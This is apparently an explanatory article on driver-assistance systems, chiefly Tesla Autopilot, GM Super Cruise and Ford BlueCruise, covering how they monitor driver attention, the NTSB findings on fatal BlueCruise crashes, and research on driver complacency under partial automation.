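# Attention reminders, hands-free marketing and regulation in driver assistance, and what they suggest for supervising software agents

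## What does a driver-assistance system leave to the driver?

A driver-assistance system uses sensors and software to do part of the driving while a person stays responsible for the car. The simplest versions only sound a warning or brake in an emergency. Others, such as Tesla's Autopilot, General Motors' Super Cruise and Ford's BlueCruise, steer and control the speed for as long as the driver leaves them on, and the driver is supposed to keep watching the road. Drivers don't always do this, so the cars also monitor them and sound a chime or show a dashboard message when a driver seems to have looked away. Engineers call these alerts attention reminders, and drivers call them nags.

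People doing desk work have recently begun to supervise software agents in a similar way. These agents are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on a computer and occasionally stop to request approval. Driver-assistance systems have been in use for about a decade longer and have a long record of experiments, crash investigations, recalls and lawsuits.

### Cruise control that also steers

Conventional cruise control holds one speed. Adaptive cruise control holds a speed and a following gap that the driver sets. The car brakes or eases off the throttle behind slower traffic, then returns to the set speed once the lane ahead is clear. The driver still steers. Lane centring takes over the steering, using cameras to detect the lane markings and software to plan a path between them. The power steering then makes small continuous corrections to keep the car in the middle, including on bends.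 Jacobs describes Tesla's version this way in *Tesla is making drivers pay monthly for features the car already has*.

Either feature alone counts as Level 1 in the industry's numbering. The two running together make Level 2, or partial automation, according to Mueller's *Advanced driver assistance*, an overview for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded American research body. Most carmakers now sell Level 2 systems on at least some models.

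Automatic emergency braking uses much of the same hardware as the other two features, but it does not count as automation because it acts only for a moment and then returns control to the driver. A driver using the other two features can't assume that emergency braking is on as a backup. In the 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E, a driver could switch it off and keep using BlueCruise, according to *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

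### Who has to watch the road

SAE International, an engineers' association, numbers driving automation from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (a car that drives itself anywhere, which nobody has built). The levels are more useful as a description of how driver and system divide the work than as a scale of how clever the car is. An early SAE summary table grouped them by who monitors the surroundings, with the human doing so up to Level 2 and the system from Level 3.

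| | Who monitors the road | What the person in the driver's seat must do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands-on (Level 2) | The driver | Watch the road, hands on the wheel | Tesla Autopilot |
| Hands-free (Level 2) | The driver | Watch the road, hands ready | Ford BlueCruise on approved highways |
| Eyes-off (Level 3) | The system, under set conditions | Take over when the car requests it | Mercedes-Benz Drive Pilot |
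| Level 4 | The system, within a set area or set conditions | Nothing | Waymo robotaxis |

Hands-on and hands-free driver-assistance systems are both Level 2, and the driver has the same duty to watch in either. IIHS expects a hands-free driver's hands to be "ready to grab" the wheel. The standard chart, as SAE Update (2022) printed it, classes the person at Level 2 as driving "even if your feet are off the pedals and you are not steering".

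A driver also doesn't change the level by ignoring the rules. The levels describe the role the designers intended, and under the definitions of SAE International (2016), a driver who neglects that role still has it. If a driver falls asleep while using Autopilot, the system is still Level 2, not Level 3, even though he isn't doing his part of the driving.

Level 3 systems would let the driver stop watching the road, at least for stretches, but so far they have sold poorly. Mercedes-Benz brought Drive Pilot to the United States in late 2023, and it was the only eyes-off system on sale there for personal cars until the company shelved it for the time being (Dnistran, *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead*, January 2026). Even in Germany, where Mercedes had raised the system's top speed to 95 km/h (59 mph), it could handle only a narrow range of roads and conditions.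 BMW is dropping its own eyes-off system from the 7 Series this year, and its head of development said in March that demand was not yet high enough to make the technology profitable (S&P Global, 2026). Ford and General Motors both promise eyes-off cars for 2028. Until then, an American who buys a car with driving automation will almost certainly have to supervise it.

### The four products

Tesla released Autopilot on 14 October 2015 as a software download for up to 60,000 cars already on the road, according to CAR magazine's *Look, no hands! Tesla's Autopilot mode is here* (2015). It combined adaptive cruise control with a lane-centring feature called Autosteer. Tesla stopped offering the combination on new cars in the United States and Canada in January 2026.

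Tesla's more ambitious system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), also changes lanes, makes turns and handles junctions on city streets. Edmunds' *Tesla Kills Autopilot in the United States* listed its price as $99 a month. It is still Level 2. Tesla warns on its *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* page that the system needs active supervision "and does not make the vehicle autonomous", and in Europe the company now sells it as Tesla Assisted Driving (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*).

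General Motors' Super Cruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel but requires them to keep their eyes on the road. In March 2026, the company began testing an eyes-off successor in 200 cars, each with a test driver, on highways in California and Michigan, according to Jalopnik's *GM Is Testing Eyes-Free Driving In Michigan And California* (2026).

BlueCruise, Ford's equivalent, costs about $50 a month or $495 a year, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Ford to offer its first eyes-off driver-assistance system in 2028* (2026). It works hands-free only on "Blue Zones", which are highways with entrance and exit ramps that Ford has approved from detailed maps. Elsewhere, it switches to a mode that requires hands on the wheel.

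### The job that remains

A partial automation system leaves the driver with a job that sounds small. The driver has to spot hazards, notice when the system can no longer handle the situation, and take over in time.

One task left to the driver is responding to hazards. On the night of 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E in hands-free BlueCruise was approaching a stopped Honda in the centre lane of Interstate 10 in San Antonio. A Chevrolet ahead of the Ford had just swerved out of the lane to avoid the Honda. The Ford hit the Honda at 74.7 mph, killing the Honda's driver. Investigators found no sign that either the Ford's driver or its systems had braked or steered.

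Part of the explanation is that Ford's engineers designed the adaptive cruise control not to slow down for a stationary vehicle, meaning one that the sensors have never registered as moving, when the car is travelling above 65 mph. This choice is defensible because at long range the sensors can mistake a road sign, an overpass or a bridge support for a stopped car, and braking hard on an open motorway for no reason endangers everyone behind. But NTSB investigators noted that the owner's manual says only in general terms that the feature is not a crash-avoidance system, and never mentions the 65 mph limit. So the driver had to watch for stationary vehicles above that speed, though nobody had told him the car would ignore them.

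Emergency braking did not help much either. It requires the combined radar and camera data to indicate an obstacle with high confidence. Ford's representatives told the investigators they did not expect current-generation technology to reach that confidence when a car approaches a stationary target at high speed in the dark.

Noticing a failure is hard because the system's abilities change during a drive. If the driver uses the accelerator to go past 80 mph, hands-free BlueCruise switches to its hands-required mode and signals the change with a different icon on the instrument panel. Both modes need visible lane markings on each side. A work zone with narrowed lanes will typically end hands-free driving, but one with only a lower speed limit will not, and the car may continue at its old speed unless the driver has also turned on a separate speed-limit feature. A driver can lose track of these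 changes and be wrong about whether the system is on or what it is doing, which researchers call mode confusion.

The driver also has little time to react. At 74.7 mph, a car covers about 110 feet every second. A driver who spends three seconds on a text message and then needs a moment to work out why the car in front has swerved will have traveled well over 300 feet. A Level 3 system issues a takeover request, but a Level 2 system may not, because it can't warn of a hazard it hasn't detected.

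### Who can make a carmaker change anything

Four bodies come up again and again in the history of these systems, and their powers differ a great deal.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator, writes binding safety standards, such as the one that will require emergency braking on nearly all new light vehicles by September 2029. It also makes carmakers report certain crashes that involve automation, investigates suspected defects, and can order a recall if a company refuses to hold one. But its knowledge of crashes depends on what the companies find out. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks late, when the driver wrote about it on an internet forum that Ford staff happened to monitor, and reported it to NHTSA only after that.

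The NTSB has no such authority. Its investigators examine a crash, and its board names a probable cause and recommends changes to regulators and companies, who may decline them. In its 2026 report on the Ford crashes, the NTSB made six new recommendations and repeated an old one, that NHTSA should require new cars to detect drunk drivers.

IIHS and the European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP) can't order carmakers to do anything either. They test cars and publish ratings, relying on buyers to read the ratings and on carmakers to want good ones. Since 2024 IIHS has graded the safeguards around partial automation as good, acceptable, marginal or poor. Ratings can change what carmakers do across the industry. IIHS and NHTSA also brokered a voluntary promise by 20 carmakers to fit emergency braking as standard. By the 2023 deadline, all 20 said that at least 95% of their lighter new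 vehicles had it, years before the federal requirement takes effect.

A recall is the strongest of these tools. In law, it means that a manufacturer formally declares a safety defect, notifies the owners and provides a free remedy. If the defect is in software, the remedy can arrive over the air, without the visit to a dealer that the word "recall" suggests. The largest recall in this field was handled over the air. In December 2023, Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars because Autosteer's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse by drivers. According to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023), the first cars were due to receive new software on or shortly after 12 December, and the company planned to post letters to owners two months later.

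That recall was "voluntary" in the sense that NHTSA did not order it, though the agency can order recalls and seldom has to. NHTSA had opened its investigation in August 2021, expanded it in June 2022, and met with Tesla several times in the autumn of 2023 to discuss what it expected. Tesla stated on the record that it disagreed with the agency's analysis, but it recalled the cars to close the matter.

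### What the customer is paying for

Most of the new software in the Tesla recall added more alerts and checks on the driver. A reminder protects people only if it interrupts drivers and brings their eyes back to the road or their hands back to the wheel, but buyers pay to avoid those interruptions.

Under Ford's pricing, a Mach-E owner who lets the BlueCruise subscription lapse keeps adaptive cruise control and lane centring, and can still use them together with hands on the wheel. The subscription, at $495 a year, buys permission to take them off. Geo News' *Elon Musk drops Tesla Autopilot feature in US to promote FSD subscriptions* quotes Musk, Tesla's chief executive, as saying that the big jump in value will come "when you can be on your phone or sleeping for the entire ride". He was talking about a future version of FSD, but people buy the present one with that ride in mind.

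Some evidence suggests that drivers turn off interruptions when the car lets them. Mueller cites a count of more than 2,000 vehicles brought to dealerships in 2023. Emergency braking, which most drivers rarely notice, was on in 93% of them. In cars whose lane-departure system could only warn, the warning was on in 57%. A 2016 study found that drivers were more likely to leave lane systems on if they vibrated than if they beeped. Neither recorded why drivers had switched systems off, and a lane warning differs somewhat from a reminder to look up. Still, carmakers have to decide how soon and how loudly to sound that reminder for customers who may switch off other warnings.

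## How does a car tell whether its driver is paying attention?

Attention is a state of mind, and no sensor in a car measures it directly. A driver monitoring system uses sensors and software to estimate whether the driver is attending to the road, based on the position of the hands and the direction of the face and eyes. Carmakers use torque sensors in the steering, touch sensors in the rim of the wheel, and cameras pointed at the driver. All three can indicate that a driver is attentive when the driver is thinking about something else.

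### Hands on the wheel

Electric power steering needs a sensor that measures torque, or twisting force, to work out how much help to give the driver. A carmaker can use the same sensor to check for hands on the wheel at almost no extra cost. It detects the force when a driver turns the wheel slightly, or when the driver's hands drag on the wheel as the car turns it. According to a 2018 Tesla release note reproduced in Not Tesla App's *Statistics Overview*, Autosteer checks for "light resistance as the steering wheel turns".

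A driver with both hands on the wheel can therefore still get a warning, because hands resting lightly on it produce almost no torque on a straight road. According to the same release note, Tesla changed the alert from "Hold Steering Wheel" to "Apply light force to steering wheel", expecting drivers to see it less often.

The opposite error, treating an inattentive driver as attentive, is more dangerous. Force on the wheel is poor evidence of where the driver is looking, and a system that accepts an occasional nudge allows long gaps between nudges. In a fatal 2016 crash near Williston, Florida, Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes of the trip and had detected torque on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds, about 1% of that time, according to the NTSB. In its hands-required mode, BlueCruise shows a message after 15 seconds without torque. A car travelling at 74.7 mph covers about 500 metres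 in 15 seconds, although a camera also checks the driver's gaze in this mode.

Drivers respond to these messages. During the drive that ended in the San Antonio crash, BlueCruise twice dropped from hands-free to hands-required mode and displayed a message to hold the wheel, and both times the sensor detected the driver's torque on it within two seconds. But he spent most of the last 5 seconds before the crash looking at the console screen.

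A capacitive sensor detects contact instead of force. Electrodes under the rim's covering carry a small electric charge, and because the human body conducts electricity, a hand on the rim changes how much charge they can store. The sensor registers this change even when the driver applies no force, so a relaxed grip on a straight road no longer sets off a warning. Hands that conduct poorly are harder to detect. Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026) lists cold, dry or calloused fingers and non-conductive gloves as conditions in which a dashboard control must still respond, and the same physics applies to a wheel rim.

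Touching the steering wheel is no better than applying force to it as evidence that a driver is watching the road. A second fatal BlueCruise crash happened in Philadelphia in March 2024. Two seconds before impact, the car's camera photographed the driver with her forearms apparently resting on the wheel and a rectangular object, probably a phone, in her hand. A touch sensor might well have counted her as holding the wheel.

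### Eyes on the road

Hands-free systems can't require hands on the wheel, so they depend on a camera. Ford and General Motors mount theirs on the steering column, facing the driver. Tesla's *About Autopilot* says the cabin camera, on cars that have one, is in the rear-view mirror. Most such cameras use near-infrared light, which works at night and is invisible to the driver. Software finds the face in each image and estimates which way the head and eyes are pointing.

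A driver's eyes are harder to track than the head. Euro NCAP distinguishes "owl" movements, in which the driver turns the whole head, from "lizard" movements, in which the head stays facing forward and mostly the eyes move. A system that tracks only the head will detect a driver who turns to talk to a passenger but miss one who lowers only their eyes to read a message.

The estimate also has a margin of error, and the NTSB's investigators allowed for up to 4.1 degrees with the camera in the Mustang Mach-E. At 36 inches from the driver's eyes, roughly the distance to the bottom of the windscreen, this comes to 2.6 inches. Near that edge, the software can't reliably tell a look at the road from a look at the top of the dashboard.

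A gaze estimate gives a direction but no distance, so it can't identify the object the driver is looking at. The investigators tested this in November 2024 with a parked Mach-E at a Ford site in Dearborn, Michigan. A man in the driver's seat looked in turn at several markers, some on the windscreen and some below it, while the investigators read the system's output on a screen. When his hands were empty, the software located all five glances correctly. When he held a phone in his line of sight to the road and looked at it, the software recorded him as looking through the windscreen, whichever way up he held it. The test involved only one man in one stationary car, so it can't show how often drivers go undetected in this way. But the error occurred because the camera was positioned where it couldn't see what was between the driver and the road, so a better estimate of the angle of his eyes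 would not have helped.

Sometimes the camera can't see the driver properly. *Super Cruise*, an owners' page from General Motors' truck brand GMC, lists low sun, cups, food and hands among the causes. The car then shows a message and won't offer hands-free driving. Euro NCAP expects a camera to work in anything from bright daylight to near darkness, and with drivers who wear face masks or have beards longer than 15 centimetres. It accepts that the camera may fail with very dark sunglasses, hats, long fringes and thick eyelash make-up, as long as the car alerts the driver within ten seconds.

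Even a perfect gaze tracker would show only that a driver's eyes were pointed at the road. GMC warns owners that Super Cruise can't determine whether the driver is "awake, asleep, impaired or properly focused on safe driving". Ford designed the Mach-E's camera system to detect only distraction. A separate drowsiness feature measures how much the driver's steering varies, so it can't work while BlueCruise is steering.

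### From a glance to an alert

According to the NTSB's account of BlueCruise 1.0, the driver has to look at the road and apply some torque to the wheel to start hands-free driving. From then on, the software assigns the driver's gaze to one of several zones, including the windscreen, the instrument cluster, the upper and lower parts of the centre console, the front side windows and the footwells. It treats only the windscreen as attentive, so it counts a driver who checks the next lane through a side window as looking away.

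A timer starts when the driver's gaze leaves the windscreen, and at 5 seconds the system treats him as distracted. A message appears on the instrument cluster, and a chime also sounds if he is looking anywhere else and might miss it. If he keeps looking at the cluster, the chime sounds 3 seconds later. After that, the sound becomes continuous and the car adds an alert the driver can feel. If he still doesn't look back at the road, the car brakes to 10 km/h (6.2 mph) or, where it can't find the lane lines, to a complete stop.

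Braking has its own risk, because a car that crawls or stops in a highway lane becomes the kind of obstacle the Ford in San Antonio hit. Braking makes most sense when the driver has fallen ill or passed out and a louder chime won't rouse them. Euro NCAP's definition of an emergency function also allows the car to move to a slower lane or the hard shoulder before it stops.

Super Cruise gives most of its alerts through a light bar on the steering wheel, which glows green while the car is steering. The bar flashes green when the camera system detects that the driver may not be watching the road. If that goes on too long, it flashes red, with beeps or a vibrating seat, and the driver has to steer. According to OnStar, General Motors' connected-car service, Super Cruise disengages at this stage and the car coasts until the driver takes the wheel. If the driver doesn't, a voice prompt follows,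 and the car brakes to a stop in its lane, turns on the hazard lights and calls an OnStar adviser. Super Cruise then stays locked out until the driver switches the ignition off and on again.

Super Cruise can flash red for reasons other than the driver looking away. In a 2022 bulletin to dealers, GM noted that the system may need the driver to take over for many reasons, and that it signals this with the red light, a message and a sound or vibration. Cadillac's Super Cruise guide from the same year links the flashing red bar to conditions in which the system can't operate properly. A driver may not know at first whether his own inattention or a driving condition triggered the alert. GM wrote the bulletin because some customers were having trouble cancelling the red alert after they had taken control.

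When a driver turns on Autosteer, according to Tesla, a chime sounds and the touchscreen briefly shows a reminder to watch the road and keep hands on the wheel. The warnings that follow escalate, and a driver who ignores them loses Autopilot for the rest of the drive. The software for the December 2023 recall added an eventual suspension for drivers who repeatedly fail the attention checks, according to Tesla's *Update Vehicle Firmware to Prevent Driver Misuse of Autosteer*. Some of the recalled cars had no cabin camera, and without one Autopilot has no direct evidence of where the driver is looking.

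| | Autopilot | Super Cruise | BlueCruise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software date | Version 2023.44.30 (December 2023); warnings and lockout from an undated Tesla manual | Undated GMC page; Cadillac's 2022 guide describes the same lockout | Version 1.0, the latest for the 2022 Mach-E in March 2024 |
| Sensor | Steering torque, plus a cabin camera on some cars | Camera on the steering column | Camera on the steering column, plus torque in hands-required mode |
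| First alert | No time on Tesla's pages | No time on GMC's page | After 5 seconds of continuous off-road gaze, or 15 seconds without torque in hands-required mode |
| Escalation | Increasingly urgent warnings, then Autopilot disengages | Green flashes, red flashes with beeps or seat vibration, voice prompt, stop in lane | Message, chime, continuous sound with an alert the driver can feel, braking |
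| Lockout | For the rest of the drive; eventual suspension after repeated failures | Until the driver switches the ignition off and on | None in the NTSB's description |
| Permitted roads | Intended for controlled-access highways, though drivers can use it elsewhere | Mapped, compatible roads | Hands-free on Blue Zones; hands-required on most roads with suitable lane markings |

Carmakers keep changing the software, so the timings of BlueCruise 1.0 may not apply to newer cars. By 2026 BlueCruise was in its fifth generation and available on 97% of controlled-access highways in the United States and Canada, according to CarPro's *NTSB Cites Driver Inattention in BlueCruise Fatal Crashes*. In *Super Cruise 101*, General Motors expected Super Cruise to cover about 750,000 miles of road in the two countries by the end of 2025.

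Restricting where a hands-free system can run is separate from monitoring the driver. A map can be used to keep the system off roads with cross traffic, regardless of how the driver behaves. Tesla also designed Autosteer for controlled-access highways, but relied on drivers to use it only there. The recall software added checks on drivers who used Autosteer elsewhere, but did not block them from doing so.

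### Thirty seconds at 74.7 mph

In BlueCruise 1.0, the 5-second timer resets whenever the camera system detects the driver looking at the windscreen for as little as 0.2 seconds. Ford told the NTSB of one exception, which it considers unusual. A driver who gets an alert while looking far from the road, such as at the floor, has to look at the road for longer to reset the timer.

Suppose a driver travelling at 74.7 mph looks at a screen for 4.5 seconds, looks up for half a second, and does this six times in a row. He looks away for 27 of those 30 seconds, and the car travels about 900 metres while he is looking away. The timer reaches 4.5 seconds six times and never sounds an alert.

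A rule that adds the glances together would count him as distracted. Euro NCAP's protocol does this once a driver has looked away for a total of 10 seconds in any 30-second period. This driver has looked away for 4.5 seconds by the end of his first glance and 9 by the end of his second. He passes 10 one second into his third, 11 seconds after he first looked away, when the car has gone about 370 metres.

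Euro NCAP's rules would catch him sooner, because they also count a single long glance away from the road as a distraction. The carmaker sets the threshold at between 3 and 4 seconds. The running total is more useful against shorter glances. If the driver looks away for 2.5 seconds at a time, with half a second on the road in between, no single glance is long enough to trigger an alert, but his eyes are off the road for 25 seconds out of 30.

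| Rule | 4.5 seconds away, 0.5 back | 2.5 seconds away, 0.5 back |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds without a break, reset by a 0.2-second look (BlueCruise 1.0) | No alert | No alert |
| One glance of 3 to 4 seconds (Euro NCAP) | Alert after 3 to 4 seconds | No alert |
| 10 seconds in total within 30 (Euro NCAP) | Alert after 11 seconds | Alert after 11.5 seconds |

A running total also needs a reset rule, or a driver who has put the phone away would keep getting alerts for it. The October 2025 version of Euro NCAP's protocol, which the NTSB consulted, required a 2-second look at the road to reset the total. Under Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026), testers use the reset time the carmaker declares, and carmakers can also propose other ways of detecting repeated glances. The protocol still describes the distraction as over only when the driver has looked at the road for long enough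 to understand the situation fully, and half a second would hardly be enough for that.

The driver in San Antonio behaved rather like the invented one. In the last 5 seconds before the crash, he looked at the console screen three times, for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds. He looked at the road for 0.4 seconds after each of the first two looks and for 0.2 seconds after the third. The system classed him as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence. He had received alerts 29 and 8 seconds before impact, each after a longer look away. The NTSB calculated that his eyes were off the road for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. A 10-second limit on total time looking away would probably have set off another alert, if he never looked at the road long enough to reset the count.

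### Where to set the threshold

A shorter timer catches more distracted drivers but also produces more false alarms, because drivers have good reasons to look away from the windscreen. They check mirrors, read the speedometer and look for a gap in the next lane, and on a busy road some of these glances take a while.

As an invented example, suppose a driver looks away from the road 1,000 times, 980 times as part of driving and 20 times at a phone. If 2% of the driving glances and 70% of the phone glances last longer than 3 seconds, a 3-second threshold produces about 34 alerts, about 20 of them false, and misses 6 phone glances. If 0.2% of the driving glances and 30% of the phone glances last longer than 5 seconds, a 5-second threshold cuts the false alerts to about 2 but misses 14 phone glances. Most alerts at the 3-second threshold are false because driving glances are so much more common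 than phone glances.

Ford made a similar trade-off when it designed the cruise control to ignore stationary vehicles at high speed. A false attention reminder is less dangerous than needless hard braking, but it can annoy a driver much more often. In a 2025 service bulletin, GM described customers whose Super Cruise engaged for a few seconds, then flashed green as if they had looked away, then flashed red and returned steering to them. Others got a message that the system could not recognise their face.

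Better sensing can reduce both errors at once. Software that can tell a glance at a mirror from a glance at the console can allow more time for the mirror. Seeing Machines' *European NCAP Driver State Monitoring Protocols* (2026) points out that these places are often close together, and that a system that can't tell them apart has to apply the same 3-second limit to both, so drivers get more alerts for looking at things they need to look at. Seeing Machines sells driver-monitoring technology and benefits if carmakers pay for accuracy, but its argument follows from the layout of the cabin.

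The threshold could also vary with road conditions. The NTSB noted that BlueCruise 1.0 was not designed to alert drivers sooner in harder conditions, so it used the same timer in the Philadelphia work zone, with its narrowed lanes and limited shoulders, as on an open highway. A shorter timer in such conditions would produce more false alarms per mile, but only on the small part of a journey where a missed hazard is most likely to matter.

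A car can also respond to a glance away from the road by making its safety systems react earlier, so the driver hears nothing if the road ahead is clear. Euro NCAP gives carmakers points if collision warning, emergency braking or lane support reacts earlier while the driver is looking away, but no points for warning a driver who looks at a mirror or the instrument cluster. Under its test procedure, forward-collision support should change within a second of the driver's eyes leaving the road, much sooner than any of the timers above.

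## Why do drivers stop watching, and do reminders help?

Driver monitoring systems have timers because drivers look away. Some lose focus because little happens while the car steers. Others look away because nothing went wrong the many times they did so before, or because they turned the system on to do something else. Drivers usually respond to reminders within seconds, but it is much less certain that reminders keep them attentive afterwards. In one month-long study, drivers learned to respond faster while spending more time on other things.

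### Watching for something that rarely happens

Vigilance, the ability to keep watching for a rare signal, fades with time. In *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper about the operators of automated industrial plants, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge noted that even a highly motivated person can watch a display effectively for only about half an hour if very little happens on it.

Bainbridge argued that automation leaves people with this task. Engineers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Operators are bad at watching. They also get worse at taking over, because they seldom run the plant by hand, so they lose practice and come to an emergency without a feel for what the plant has been doing. She saw an irony in replacing an operator with a more reliable machine and then asking the operator to check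 the machine.

A driver using partial automation is in a similar position but has seconds to react, while a plant operator may have minutes. In its report on the two fatal Ford crashes, the NTSB cited decades of research across several industries as evidence that people are poorly suited to monitoring automation and prone to complacency.

Unlike fading vigilance, complacency builds up over weeks or years of success. A driver who has checked the car's position a thousand times and found it correct each time has good evidence that the next check is unnecessary. Guy Mangiamele, who runs a car-testing firm, warns in Carscoops' *Self-Driving Tech Was Supposed To Be Safer* that it may take 500 or 1,000 miles, but at some point the system will get something wrong. By then the driver has become used to traveling without having to intervene.

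The same article describes the crash of Kyle Shanahan, head coach of the San Francisco 49ers, who had used Tesla's Full Self-Driving for years. He wrongly assumed that the system was on and bent down to pick up his phone. His car veered into the oncoming lane, and he suffered broken bones and a concussion. He told reporters that at 20 miles an hour on autopilot, "I honestly have zero worries". That mistake, known as mode confusion, partly explains the crash, but a driver who still worried about the car would have been less likely to reach for the phone without checking that the system was on.

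It isn't clear that better instruction would have helped drivers like him. The NTSB found that unfamiliarity with the system played no part in either Ford crash, or in any crash involving a Level 2 system that it had investigated earlier. Drivers can also be complacent while watching the road. The NTSB cites work by Victor and colleagues (2018) on drivers who see a hazard ahead and still expect the car to deal with it.

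Some drivers stop watching on purpose. In a conference paper on how drivers adapt to assistance systems, Klauer explains this with risk allostasis theory, according to which people adjust how hard driving is for them. If the car makes driving easier, they go faster, follow more closely or do something else. Klauer cites an experiment by Llaneras and colleagues, who gave drivers a simple but reliable system that handled steering and speed. Most of the drivers took up moderately or highly complex secondary tasks and spent more time looking away from the road ahead.

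The NTSB distinguishes unintentional disengagement, such as a wandering mind, from intentional misuse. Its example of misuse is a driver who played a game on his phone while Autopilot steered before a fatal crash in Mountain View, California, in 2018. A gaze camera is more likely to detect a driver looking at a phone than a bored driver who is trying to follow the rules and stares straight ahead.

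### When a better system leaves more failures

Complacency can cancel out an improvement in the technology. In a simple model, a failure does harm only if the driver misses it:

failures left over = system failures × share the driver misses

Suppose a system fails 10 times in 100,000 miles and its driver catches 90% of the failures, missing one. Engineers then improve the system so that it fails only twice in the same distance. Someone who drives 10,000 miles a year with it now meets a failure once every five years instead of once a year. If he relaxes so much that he catches only 40% of them, he misses 1.2 failures per 100,000 miles, 20% more than before, even though the system fails a fifth as often.

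| System failures per 100,000 miles | Share the driver catches | Failures left over |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 1.0 |
| 2 | 90% | 0.2 |
| 2 | 50% | 1.0 |
| 2 | 40% | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0.5 |

The improvement makes driving safer as long as the share of missed failures grows by a smaller factor than the failure rate falls. In this example, the driver could go from missing 10% of failures to missing 50% before the benefit disappeared. In the last row, the car fails only once in 200,000 miles, so it does better than the original car with its careful driver even if the person in the seat is asleep. The danger is greatest between these two cases, when failures are too rare to hold the driver's attention but still frequent enough that someone needs to watch for them.

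All the percentages here are invented, and the model treats every failure as equally serious. Real percentages would be hard to measure. Researchers can record where drivers look and how they respond to reminders, but a month-long study of a few dozen drivers will include very few serious failures for them to catch or miss.

Some evidence suggests that drivers relax as systems improve. According to the NTSB, research by Reagan and colleagues found that later-generation systems, which steered for longer without a break, led to considerably more secondary activity than earlier systems from the same carmaker. This supports the direction of the effect in the table, but it doesn't show whether the effect is large enough to outweigh the benefits of the better technology.

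### What drivers do while the car steers

Fading vigilance does not seem to be the main reason drivers stop watching, because their behaviour changes as soon as they turn automation on rather than gradually. In *Visual attention and steering wheel control* (2021), Morando and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) tested whether time spent in automation explains the change. They recorded 16 Tesla owners on free-flowing highways and coded where they looked and how they held the wheel before, during and after using Autopilot. Glances down and towards the centre console increased above 18% immediately after the drivers turned it on, and the proportion of hands-free driving went up by 32%.

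Vigilance can't fade in a few seconds. Long-term complacency and deliberate choice both fit the timing better, because these drivers owned their cars and had presumably already learned what Autopilot would do for them.

A related MIT study, *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements*, analysed 290 occasions when drivers turned Autopilot off themselves, outside any emergency. Drivers looked away from the road for longer with Autopilot on than without it. They made fewer off-road glances related to driving, which would include a look at a mirror. Glances unrelated to driving, down or towards the centre console, were the most frequent and the longest, and 22% of them lasted more than 2 seconds. NHTSA recommends a maximum of 2 seconds for a single off-road glance in its design guidelines for in-car electronics. BlueCruise 1.0 would not have sounded an alert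 until the driver had looked away for 5 seconds.

The length of drivers' looks at the road hardly changed, so the extra inattention came from longer looks away. The sample was limited to people who were about to take the wheel, and they may behave differently from people in the middle of an uneventful hour.

The best evidence on how drivers' behaviour changes over weeks comes from *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (Reagan, Teoh and colleagues, 2021), in which volunteers drove a Volvo S90. The car has Pilot Assist, Volvo's Level 2 system, which requires hands on the wheel. Late in the trial, drivers using Pilot Assist were more likely to be doing something that occupied their eyes and hands than they were early on, or than when they drove without automation.

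Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025) repeated their earlier analysis with 29 drivers in three groups in *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*. They estimated the odds of seeing a driver distracted, or with both hands off the wheel, during manual driving, with adaptive cruise control alone and with Pilot Assist. The groups drove different versions of the software because Volvo updated the cars during the three years of data collection.

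| Group | Drivers | Software | Distraction with Pilot Assist |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | Original | Higher in weeks 3 and 4 than in weeks 1 and 2 |
| B | 10 | Updated lane centring | Higher in weeks 3 and 4 than in weeks 1 and 2 |
| C | 9 | Updated lane centring and attention reminders | High throughout the month |

In IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), all three groups ate, groomed themselves or used electronics more often with Pilot Assist than without it, however much they used the system. Drivers in group C were distracted for more than 30% of the time they used it. They were also the only group with the updated reminders, but this doesn't show that the reminders failed, because the researchers had changed their recruitment before group C and took only people who did a lot of highway driving, where the system works best. The extra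 highway driving might have hidden a benefit from the new reminders, and Reagan said the team couldn't be sure that the software explained any difference between the groups.

Comparing a driver's behaviour with the system on and off can also mislead, because a driver who wants to answer a message may switch Pilot Assist on first, since that seems safer. If he would have answered the message anyway, the system has affected the timing of his distraction without adding to the total. Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli (2024), in *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems*, point out that distraction is also common among drivers with no automation. Still, drivers' choice of when to use Pilot Assist can't easily explain why distraction with it grew between the two halves of the month in groups A and B, unless that choice also changed.

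### A study in which drivers watched more closely

Not every study finds an immediate loss of attention. Strayer, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers’ Experiences and Behavior*, used an experiment, observation of everyday driving and a survey to study people who had never used a Level 2 system. In the first session, they paid more attention to their surroundings under partial automation than when driving manually, which is sensible with an unfamiliar system.

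After six to eight weeks of practice, attention under automation had dropped significantly on the simpler highway. The researchers also recorded two patterns of electrical brain activity that they took as signs of mental workload and engagement. Neither gave evidence that workload or engagement fell under automation. The eye data and the brain recordings therefore supported different conclusions, and using only one of them would have led to a more confident conclusion than the evidence justified.

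The drivers were also less likely to turn the system on in heavy traffic or bad weather, according to AutoVision News' *AAA Research Shows Drivers Become Comfortable With ADAS Over Time*. But they received more and more attention warnings over the six to eight weeks. Morando, Victor and Dozza (2019) found in *A Reference Model for Driver Attention in Automation* that drivers' glances depended closely on whether they were following another car and how light it was, as well as on the automation.

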